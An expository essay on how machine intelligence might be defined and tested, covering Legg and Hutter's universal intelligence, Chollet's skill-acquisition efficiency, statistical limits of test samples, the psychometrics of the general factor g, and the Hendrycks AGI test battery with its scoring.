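Universal intelligence does not require an agent to win in every environment, since a bad result in one only lowers its score. Breadth raises the score, however. Legg and Hutter calculate that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score below a crude program that only tallies which actions have led to rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess. They also accept that a giant lookup table like Block's would count as intelligent if it performed well enough.

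Legg and Hutter refuse to define intelligence by any particular set of tests, and they explain why by comparing it to randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check this directly, so statisticians test for many known patterns instead. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. The digits of π, for example, pass the usual statistical tests even though a short program can print them. Legg and Hutter would rather keep the strong definition and improve the tests.

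But nobody can calculate Υ. There are infinitely many environments, and we have no general way to find K(μ) even for one of them. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time and others never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for telling them apart.

Another weakness is that the score measures less variety than the formula suggests. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones.

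### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in a few bits. Legg and Hutter therefore fix a *reference machine*, which amounts to choosing a language. A translator of fixed length can convert programs from any such language to any other, so switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. This matters little for the complexity of a very long string. In Υ, however, K is an exponent, and lowering it by 20 bits multiplies an environment's weight by about a million.

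Suppose another language describes Switch in 5 bits and Slide in 3. Sprinter's score becomes 0.9/32 + 0.2/8 = 0.053 and Planner's becomes 0.4/32 + 1.0/8 = 0.138. Planner is now the more intelligent of the two, though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter considered AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier. Hutter and Legg later derived Υ from the theory of AIXI, which is why AIXI earns the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter constructed an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever, as in the example of the red and blue buttons. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. If the environment gets 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also proved that any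 computable policy, even doing nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some reference machine. They concluded that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter call such reference machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one in good faith. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. That may be true, but researchers have not found a satisfactory definition of a natural reference machine. So the formula avoids the contradiction in "every possible test" only by relying on a choice of language, which has much the same effect as a choice of tests.

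### The anytime test

Legg and Hutter left building a practical test to later work. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already built a precedent, the C-Test, from letter sequences of known complexity. One of the easier ones is a, d, g, j, which continues with m. Because K is uncomputable, he used a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. A program that runs forever can't count as simple, so the search for the simplest one can stop.

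In the C-Test, people only complete patterns. In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test in which the subject acts and gets rewards, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. They wanted it to work for people, animals and machines at any level of ability. The tester draws an environment at random, with simple ones more likely, and gives the subject a short time in it. The next environment is more complex and lasts longer if the subject does well, and is easier if it does badly. The test is called an *anytime test* because the tester can stop at any point and still have a score, which gets more reliable the longer the test goes on.

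Hernández-Orallo and Dowe left out environments in which the subject's actions stop affecting its rewards. This excludes Leike and Hutter's trap, where the first action determines all later rewards. They also balanced the rewards so that random behaviour would earn zero on average.

In 2011 Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues tried a simplified version on people and on Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns by trial and error. The two did about equally well, probably because small abstract environments leave out most of what people are good at, such as using language and knowledge of the world. Few people would conclude from this result that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person.

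### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measures intelligence over a *scope*, a chosen range of tasks, instead of on a universal scale. He thinks that for comparisons with humans, these should be tasks that humans can learn. He also sees human intelligence as specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of dots on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining dot.

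Chollet's main objection to judging machines by their scores is that developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enormous amounts of training data. Nobody could build Block's table, but someone could build a program that stores millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move. When it meets a new situation, it makes the move stored with the most similar one. With enough examples, it could master any game that can supply unlimited data, though it can hardly generalise.

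When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer this about a machine without knowing how it acquired the skill. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". Roughly, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and he averages this over the tasks in the scope, weighted by how much we value them. He measures everything except skill by program length, as a share of the shortest program that does the task well enough. *Priors* are the share of that solution already present in the system at the start. *Experience* is the relevant information it gets from training, counting only what is new to it at each step. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that you could not get from the starting system and the simplest program that handles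 the training examples perfectly.

Suppose that two systems learn an unfamiliar board game and both reach a skill of 0.9. Both start with priors of 0.1, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for each. The first needs experience of only 0.2, so its result is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.5. The second needs experience of 0.8, so its result is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.5. A test of skill alone would score them equally, but on Chollet's measure the first is three times as intelligent as the second.

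A defender of the tests-only criterion could answer that people can test learning too. You could invent a game, give both systems twenty practice rounds and see which one plays better. This answer works well for experience, and Chollet's ARC puzzles take a similar approach, with only a few examples for each puzzle. It is less convincing for priors. If a machine does well after twenty rounds, it may have learned fast, or its developers may have trained it on thousands of similar games. You can't tell which from its results without knowing how they made it.

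Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. His formula has the same weakness as Legg and Hutter's. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) gives the example of a task whose generalisation difficulty is 1/100 in one programming language. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1. The quantities in the formula are also uncomputable. Gurevich thinks the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency doesn't need the formula, and I see no reason to disagree.

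### What a run of random passes shows

Nobody can run every test, even within a limited scope, so testers use a sample. If they draw it at random, they can use statistics to learn quite a lot from it.

Suppose there is a defined population of tests and the machine would fail a share p of them. The chance that it passes one test drawn at random is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run of passes is very unlikely. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

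(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For n = 100, the bound is about 3 per cent (exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95 per cent). If the population contains 10,000 tests, a machine that has passed 100 out of 100 might still fail nearly 300 of them. To lower the bound to 0.1 per cent, the machine would have to pass about 3,000 random tests in a row. The bound stays above zero unless the sample includes the whole population, so a perfect record on a smaller sample doesn't prove that the machine would pass every test.

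The draws also have to be independent. Suppose the 100 tests consist of 20 versions each of five puzzle types, and the machine either passes every version of a type or fails them all. The testers have then made only five independent draws. The upper bound on the share of puzzle types it fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 per cent.

### When people choose the tests

Like Shieber's bound for random questions, the 3/n bound doesn't carry over to tests that people devise, because there is no list of all the tests they might think of and no probability attached to each. If somebody says that a machine fails at most 3 per cent of these tests, it is therefore unclear which set of tests the percentage refers to.

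Suppose there are 10,000 tasks and the machine fails 2,000 of them, all of which require it to remember what happened several days earlier. If testers chose 100 tasks at random, the machine would pass them all with probability 0.8^100, or about 1 in 5 billion. But testers who have one afternoon for each task will never choose any of those 2,000. The machine will then pass all 100, and the formula will put its failure rate at no more than 3 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. Running another thousand afternoon tasks would move the bound even further below the true rate.

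Choosing the tests can also make the evidence stronger. Legg's team would search for tasks the machine fails, and good searchers may find a rare weakness that a random sample would miss. A fruitless search is stronger evidence the more likely the team was to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose that likelihood is 90 per cent. A fruitless search is then ten times as probable for a machine with no weakness as for a machine with one. By Bayes' rule, someone who gave the machine a 10 per cent chance of having no weakness should raise that to about 53 per cent. The team's success rate can't be estimated from the 3/n formula, but one could estimate it by giving the team machines with known weaknesses and counting how many it finds.

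### From tested tasks to untested ones

Even a perfect random sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) asks when success on tested tasks justifies a claim about other tasks. He calls such a claim *projectible* if the evidence supports extending the result to those other tasks.

The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which supports the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence fits the claim that all emeralds are grue equally well. But an emerald first examined after that date would be green under the first claim and blue under the second.

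Test results have the same problem, and the rival claims are much less contrived. Suppose a machine does well at law, mathematics, coding and spatial puzzles. It may be good at reasoning in general, or only at short problems in a familiar format that come with all the information it needs. Both claims predict these results, and adding a fifth subject in the same format won't show which is right. Reynolds argues that testers should vary the conditions they suspect make a difference, or sample the tasks they care about. Background knowledge also helps them judge which differences are likely to matter.

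He illustrates this with an invented law firm that wants to use an AI research assistant. The firm tries it on 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employer has to give. Lawyers check every memo and find serious defects in one termination memo and 18 notice memos. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of serious defects is 2.35 per cent for termination clauses, which is within the firm's limit of 3 per cent. For notice periods, even the lower bound is 5.9 per cent. Both kinds of request are employment law, but a good result on one would have been a poor guide to the other.

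Reynolds also warns against combining results that don't fit together. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99 per cent of the fake citations in an AI system's drafts. These results don't show that the reviewed drafts will be reliable, because the system might leave out an important case in one draft out of five, and neither study measured omissions.

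Broad claims about a machine are still possible, but only if the tests cover a broad range of conditions. If a machine passes 10,000 random tasks that each take an hour, the upper bound on its failure rate at such tasks is 0.03 per cent. Its failure rate on week-long tasks could still be as high as 100 per cent. If it also passes ten week-long tasks drawn at random, that upper bound falls to 26 per cent.

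## Human psychometrics: what a general factor shows

Psychologists routinely draw broad conclusions about people from short tests. The results of a two-hour battery help to predict how people will do in a year of medical school or a career in sales, neither of which the battery could include. According to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the general factor in such batteries predicts academic achievement, job performance, income, health and length of life, among other things. Whether a battery could support equally broad conclusions about a machine depends on why it supports them about people.

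### Spearman's finding

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared the abilities of schoolchildren. At a boys' preparatory school he collected rankings in four subjects and in music, and used a one-stringed instrument to find the smallest difference in pitch each boy could hear. He then calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, which measures how closely they agree. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

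| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Boys who did well in classics also tended to do well in maths and to hear smaller differences in pitch. Psychologists call this pattern a *positive manifold*. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as the most replicated result in intelligence research.

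A positive correlation is only a tendency, and Spearman noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top of the class. But he concluded that all these activities draw to different degrees on "some common fundamental Function", and that any examination could therefore be used to estimate it. He also found narrower links. Latin grammar and Latin translation, for example, shared something that the French tests did not.

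### How to extract a general factor

A *general factor*, called *g* in human testing, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises a positive manifold. Researchers often find it with principal component analysis, which computes the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person.

Suppose a group of people takes five tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. The analyst first standardises the scores by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each test then has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 5. Because the tests all correlate equally, the best weights are equal too. The variance of the plain sum is 5 for the tests themselves plus 0.5 for each of the 20 ordered pairs, which makes 15. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, so the analyst divides by 5 and gets 3. The share of the total is

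3/5 = (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 60 per cent

The other four components explain 10 per cent each. For k tests that all correlate at r, the first component explains (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. If the five tests were uncorrelated, each component would still explain 20 per cent, so the existence of a first component shows nothing by itself.

A test's *loading* is the correlation between its scores and the factor. Here each test has a loading of √0.6, or 0.77. A related method, factor analysis, excludes the part of each score that no other test shares. In the same example it gives a general factor that explains 50 per cent of the variance, with loadings of √0.5, or 0.71.

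According to Conway and colleagues, g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in real test batteries. Roughly half of the differences between people's scores therefore come from other things, such as narrower abilities, practice and luck. In a battery of ten equally correlated tests, 40 to 60 per cent would correspond to correlations between about 0.33 and 0.56.

### Carroll's hierarchy

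In 1993, the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and arranged cognitive abilities in three levels, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. Psychologists later combined his scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to make the *Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model*. Its broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (such as vocabulary and general information), processing speed and short-term memory. *A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from this model.

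Cattell, Horn and Carroll, whose work the CHC model combines, disagreed about the general factor at its top level. Horn rejected it as a mixture of distinct abilities. Conway and colleagues accept the model as an excellent description of how test scores vary together, but they object to calling it a theory because it does not explain how anyone solves a problem.

It is also unclear which tests measure g best. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) point out in *More than "just 1 g"?* that fluid reasoning is often statistically indistinguishable from g, but the individual tests with the highest g loadings tend to be tests of knowledge, such as vocabulary. This is possible because a test's loading on g is its loading on a broader ability multiplied by that ability's loading on g. Suppose fluid reasoning loads 1.0 on g and a reasoning puzzle loads 0.65 on fluid reasoning. The puzzle's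 g loading is then 0.65. If crystallised knowledge loads only 0.85 on g but a vocabulary test loads 0.85 on crystallised knowledge, the vocabulary test's g loading is higher, at 0.72.

Cattell suggested that people invest their fluid reasoning in learning. A child who reads that "the obdurate judge refused every plea" can work out roughly what "obdurate" means, and a child who is good at this will end up with a larger vocabulary. Sarraf and colleagues consider the evidence for this theory weak. If the theory is right, a vocabulary test measures reasoning only in people who learned their words this way, and a program with a built-in dictionary would get full marks without doing any of that reasoning.

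### Does the choice of tests matter?

If every mental test draws on g, any sufficiently varied battery of tests should measure it, whatever the questions are about. Spearman later called this principle the *indifference of the indicator*. If it also held for machines, testers could use a good sample of different tests instead of every test people can devise.

There is strong evidence that different test batteries yield the same general factor in people. In 2004 Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues studied people who had taken three different batteries and extracted a general factor from each. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports that the three factors were completely correlated, and repeats the study with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. The replication was demanding because its batteries included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. Nearly all the correlations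 between the general factors were at least 0.95.

The exceptions involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, whose general factor correlated with one of the others at only 0.77. This test has four very similar sets of puzzles in which people complete a pattern. A general factor from such similar tests partly reflects whatever is peculiar to that kind of test, so the general factor is independent of the choice of tests only if the battery is varied. Carroll similarly wrote that the general factor takes on the flavour of the tests that go into it.

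These figures compare the underlying factors, after the analysis has removed most of the measurement error. One person's scores on two batteries agree less closely. Even a perfect measure of g would not fully predict scores on other tests. In the example of five tests that correlate at 0.5, suppose a sixth test also correlates at 0.5 with each of them. The sum of the five then correlates with the sixth at 2.5/√15, or 0.65. Adding more tests of the same kind can raise this only to 0.71, which leaves half of the variance in the sixth test unexplained. Someone who comes top in a long battery may therefore be ordinary at the next test, though they are unlikely to be very bad at it.

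### Four explanations of the positive manifold

**A common cause.** Spearman thought people differ in a kind of mental energy that every task uses. In the simplest version of his theory, each score is the test's loading times the person's g, plus a part specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56.

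This predicts that the classics correlations in Spearman's table should all exceed the French ones by the same ratio. The ratios are fairly close, at 1.16 for English, 1.04 for maths, 1.02 for pitch and 1.11 for music. Later researchers proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size and other candidates for the common cause. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues) says there is ample evidence that these play a major role in intelligence, but researchers have not agreed on any of them as the single cause of g.

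**Sampling.** Thomson (1916) used dice in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* to show that the same pattern can arise without a common cause. He and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys and added them up in different combinations to make scores on ten imaginary tests. Of these dice, 109 counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. Although no die affected every test, the scores passed Spearman's own check for a general factor.

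Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged in advance which dice would count towards which tests. Thomson replied that this did not matter, since he only wanted to show that Spearman's check could not distinguish such an arrangement from a general factor. In later versions of the theory, he instead supposed that the mind contains many small elements, which he called *bonds*, and that each test draws on a random sample of them.

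Suppose there are 100 bonds, whose strengths vary independently from person to person. Test A draws on 60 of them and test B on 40. On average, 60 per cent of B's 40 bonds also belong to A, so the tests share 24. If each score is the sum of the bonds it draws on, the correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two sample sizes:

24/√(60 × 40) = 0.49

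In general, tests that draw on fractions p and q of N bonds share about pqN of them, and their correlation is

pqN/√(pN × qN) = √(pq)

This model contains no general ability. The bonds are independent, and in a large battery hardly any of them contribute to every test. But Spearman's theory also predicts a correlation of √(pq) between two tests with loadings of √p and √q. *Measuring mental capacity* finds the two models statistically indistinguishable, though they give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

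Van der Maas and colleagues report three objections to Thomson's sampling theory from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although they should draw on few bonds. Repeating a list of digits correlates only modestly with repeating it backwards, although the two tasks should share most of their bonds. And brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, although damage to widely shared bonds should affect many. Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson only renamed Spearman's theory, because if any bond can help with any test, each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and the fractions p and q function as the loadings.

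Thomson himself warned in 1916 against concluding that general ability does not exist. He had shown only that the correlations could not settle whether it does.

**Mutualism.** In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another to grow. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies help the child to use memory more efficiently. The model comes from biology, where similar equations describe species in a lake:

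dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_j x_i/K_i

Here x_i is the current level of ability i, a_i is how fast it grows, K_i is the limit it would reach by itself, and M_ij is how much ability j helps it. The sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j

Suppose there are only two abilities, memory and vocabulary, and each helps the other grow with a strength of 0.5. Ann has a limit of 3 for both, and with this help both grow to 6. Ben has the same limit for vocabulary but a limit of 4 for memory. His memory grows to 7.33 and his vocabulary to 6.67, so his vocabulary is larger than Ann's only because his memory is better. If the two limits vary independently and by the same amount across the population, the final abilities correlate at 0.8.

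Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the abilities did not help one another and their limits were independent, the correlations between abilities were close to zero. When each ability slightly helped every other, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor described them well. A third simulation, in which the abilities had correlated limits but did not help one another, gave nearly the same result. The researchers could also produce a hierarchy like Carroll's by making abilities in the same group help one another more. These simulations show that mutualism could produce g, but not that it does so in real children.

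Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory revives Thomson's idea but replaces his unspecified bonds with psychological processes. On their account, answering a test question requires some processes specific to its subject, such as spatial ones, and some general attention processes, such as ignoring distractions or keeping a goal in mind. Scores on different tests correlate because many tests require some of the same attention processes, but no single process is needed for every question on every test.

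A strength in one kind of process can't make up for a weakness in another. Suppose a spatial puzzle requires both attention and spatial processes, and a person carries out the first successfully with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.9. The chance of solving the puzzle is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, and even perfect spatial skill would raise it only to 0.6. Attention therefore limits performance on many different tests. Conway and colleagues concede that the theory does not yet specify exactly what the attention processes are.

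If there is a common cause, g helps produce people's scores. On the other three accounts it only summarises them, as a consumer price index summarises prices without causing them. A positive manifold fits all four accounts, so finding one does not show that the test-takers have a single general ability. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) likewise concludes that choosing between Thomson's and Spearman's accounts would require evidence other than correlations.

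### A description of differences between people

If everyone in the world were an exact copy of one person, their test scores would differ only by luck. Psychologists could not find a general factor (g), because it describes consistent differences between people, but everyone could still read, plan and solve puzzles as well as the original person.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that factors like g describe differences between people and do not apply to the individual person. A difference in g might cause Ann's scores to differ from Ben's, but it does not follow that Ann has a part or process called g that produces her answers. To show that, researchers would have to model what happens inside her.

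The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that if g is a cause, it must be a cause within each person. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind models that treat g as a cause. On either position, finding a factor in a group does not by itself show that there is a corresponding mechanism in a person.

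Patterns across people can be the opposite of patterns within one person. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up usually makes more. Borsboom and Haslbeck write in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* that results about differences between people rarely transfer to individuals unless unrealistic assumptions hold.

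One machine's results on a thousand tests have no general factor, just as one person's height and weight have no correlation. Researchers need many machines to look for one, and some have done so by treating AI models as the test-takers. A general factor across these models would describe how they differ, but it would not show that any one of them contains a mechanism for general intelligence.

### How scores vary together and how high they are

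Beating humans on tests requires high scores, but a general factor depends only on how scores vary together. If a teacher adds 20 marks to everybody's score on every test, the correlations between the tests stay the same. Standardising the scores removes their averages before factor analysis begins.

Suppose people score 70 on each of two tests, and four machines score (90, 90), (90, 98), (98, 90) and (98, 98). Each machine beats the humans on both tests, but their scores on the two tests are uncorrelated, so the machines have no general factor. Four other machines score (10, 10), (20, 20), (30, 30) and (40, 40). Their scores correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the differences between them, but they all score below the humans on both tests.

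Neither result implies the other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that in psychology "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not simply their number. Proponents of the tests-only criterion usually mean how many abilities there are and how good they are.

A defender of the criterion could fairly reply that this is the ordinary meaning of "general", and that the word doesn't have to be used as psychologists use it. A machine could be good at many things whether or not machines have a general factor. But the defender then can't use the evidence for g in people to argue that a machine that wins on many tests must also be good at the rest. That evidence comes from studies of how people differ from one another, and those studies did not include machines.

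### Practice and the Flynn effect

Scores can also rise more than the ability the test is supposed to measure. Spearman found in 1904 that boys who took music lessons could hear pitch differences about half the size of the smallest the other boys could hear. When he left out the eleven boys without lessons, his corrected correlation between pitch discrimination and schoolwork rose from 0.69 to 0.78. He treated the effect of practice as an error to remove, because it made the pitch test a worse measure of intelligence.

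People who take an intelligence test a second time usually gain a few IQ points. Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues (2007) combined 64 studies of such gains, covering nearly 27,000 people. They found that scores rose least on the tests with the highest loadings on g. After they corrected for measurement error and other distortions, the correlation between gains and loadings was −1. They concluded that practice raises scores without raising g.

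A negative correlation between tests' g loadings and their score gains shows that the more g-loaded tests gained less, but it doesn't rule out that a rise in g contributed to all the gains. Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and gains of 2, 4 and 6 points. The correlation is −1, and it would still be −1 if every gain were 10 points larger. The loadings also depend partly on which other tests are in the battery. Still, it is hard to believe that an hour with similar puzzles makes anyone much more intelligent, and the small gains on the most g-loaded tests are consistent with that doubt.

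The *Flynn effect* is the rise in average test scores from one generation to the next during the twentieth century. The political scientist James Flynn documented it in many countries in the 1980s. In one of the largest gains, young Dutch men scored about 20 IQ points higher on a test of pattern puzzles in 1982 than in 1952. Flynn doubted that their intelligence had risen nearly that much, because the Netherlands would then have had a very large number of new geniuses, and nobody had noticed them.

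Psychologists disagree about how much of the rise is in g. Te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier (2013) found that gains tended to be smaller on more g-loaded tests, though this relation was much weaker than it is for gains from practice. Roberto Colom and colleagues (2001) found larger gains on more g-loaded tests in Spain. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) used a better method, checking five data sets for measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability have the same expected score in every generation. The tests did not meet this condition. Some of the rise must therefore have come from changes in how the tests worked, for example because later generations were more familiar with the kinds of questions used.

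Flynn later argued that the gains were real improvements in specific skills, such as reasoning about abstract categories, and that they mattered whether or not g had risen. He compared this to athletics. People who sprint fast also tend to jump high, but a generation that trains only for sprinting can get faster without jumping any higher. If he is right, a rise in scores can reflect real improvement but still be a poor guide to abilities the tests leave out.

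### When a battery supports conclusions about a person

We can infer a wider ability from test scores only if the battery is varied and the test-takers have had similar chances to prepare. Publishers of intelligence tests keep the questions secret for this reason. If somebody has memorised the answers, we can learn very little from their high score about how they would do on another test, even if the usual correlations hold among people who have not seen the answers.

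The scores also have to mean the same thing for the new test-taker as for the people in the original studies. An English vocabulary test is a good measure of g among native speakers, but it would badly underestimate a brilliant physicist who has just started to learn English, because it would mostly measure exposure to the language. A test could either underestimate or overestimate a machine.

Inferring general ability from a test score also assumes that the person can form lasting memories, which is easy to overlook because nearly everyone can. No intelligence test measures whether someone will remember taking it the next morning. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a patient, later identified as Henry Molaison, who could hardly form any lasting new memories after brain surgery for epilepsy. He forgot people soon after they left the room, yet his IQ was 112, which is above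 average. A psychologist who saw only that score would have assumed that he could hold down an ordinary job, because almost everyone with that score can remember what happened the day before.

Short test batteries work in people partly because healthy human brains have so much in common that the tests can leave most of it out. A machine may not share these features, so a tester giving it the same battery would also have to check memory, learning and whatever else the battery leaves out.

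Psychologists have compared people's test scores with their later grades and work. This is how they know that g has predictive validity, which the positive manifold alone does not guarantee. To show that a battery predicts what machines can do, researchers would have to compare the machines' scores with their work outside the tests.

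## Giving human test batteries to AI systems

In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that answered geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet cites it as an example of how developers can game such tests. They can look at the questions, work out how to solve that type of problem, and write the solution into the program. A high score then mostly reflects the programmer's reasoning.

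Modern language models learn from data instead of following hand-written solutions, and researchers have returned to giving them human tests. The fullest attempt to define AGI by a battery is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 others, including Marcus, published in October 2025. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. A score of 100 per cent on its battery means that a system is AGI.

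### How the battery works

Hendrycks's team adapted ten broad abilities from the CHC model of human abilities and gave each one 10 per cent of the total score. People's results on reasoning tests strongly predict their results on other tests, which might justify giving reasoning more weight, but the team did not assume that the same is true of AI systems. They left out physical skills. The table lists a typical task for each ability and the points two OpenAI models earned.

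| Ability | Typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Count the r's in "raspberry" | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | Multiply 2,405 by 61 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Repeat a short list of words and numbers | 2 | 4 |
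| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number after two days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Work out 9 × 10 × 11 quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many points depend on a pass mark. For Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, the team kept two private versions and presented each in pictures and in words. A machine gets nothing if it scores below the human average, half marks between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and full marks at the 90th percentile or above. For science, it gets full marks if it earns the top grade in two of three subjects on the AP exams, which American pupils take for college credit, and has not memorised the answers. Elsewhere the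 pass mark is a score on an AI benchmark, such as 80 per cent at reading clock faces.

Because of these steps, GPT-5's score of 57 per cent does not mean that it is 57 per cent as capable as an educated adult. A machine could improve from the 50th to the 89th percentile on Raven's puzzles without gaining any points in the overall score.

To measure memory storage, testers show the machine a story, a phone number or a list of 10 to 20 words. After the machine has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences, they open a new session, turn off external tools such as internet search, and check what it remembers. On the word list, the machine must recall at least 90 per cent of the words, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be right. A model that keeps nothing from one session to the next will score zero.

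GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in knowledge, reading and writing, and maths. Chollet argues that tests of generality should leave out such acquired abilities and focus on those that let a system gain new skills. Without these three domains, GPT-5 would score 28 out of 70, or 40 per cent.

Most people would also miss some of the pass marks. About nine in ten people fall below the 90th percentile on Raven's puzzles, and a typical graduate probably could not recall 18 of 20 words two days later. Hendrycks's team says a perfect score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every ability in the battery, which is a higher bar than having a degree. They published scores for two models but none for people, so it is unclear how many adults would count as generally intelligent by this standard.

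GPT-5 is also far from the latest model. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, if software lets it work as an agent. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that the remaining progress will mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who helped to write the battery, gives a 50 per cent chance that a system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030.

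### Adding up the scores

Hendrycks's team points out that a system could score 90 per cent overall with no long-term memory storage, and recommends publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, but their total is a plain average, so ten extra points in maths make up for ten missing points in memory.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the plain average with a family of *generalised means*. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, the formula is

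M_p = [(s₁^p + … + sₙ^p)/n]^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how much high scores in some domains can make up for low scores in others. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest domains. The formula gives the ordinary average when p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity.

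Suppose that one system, Even, scores 0.6 in both reasoning and memory. Another, Uneven, scores 1.0 in reasoning and 0.2 in memory.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Uneven | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

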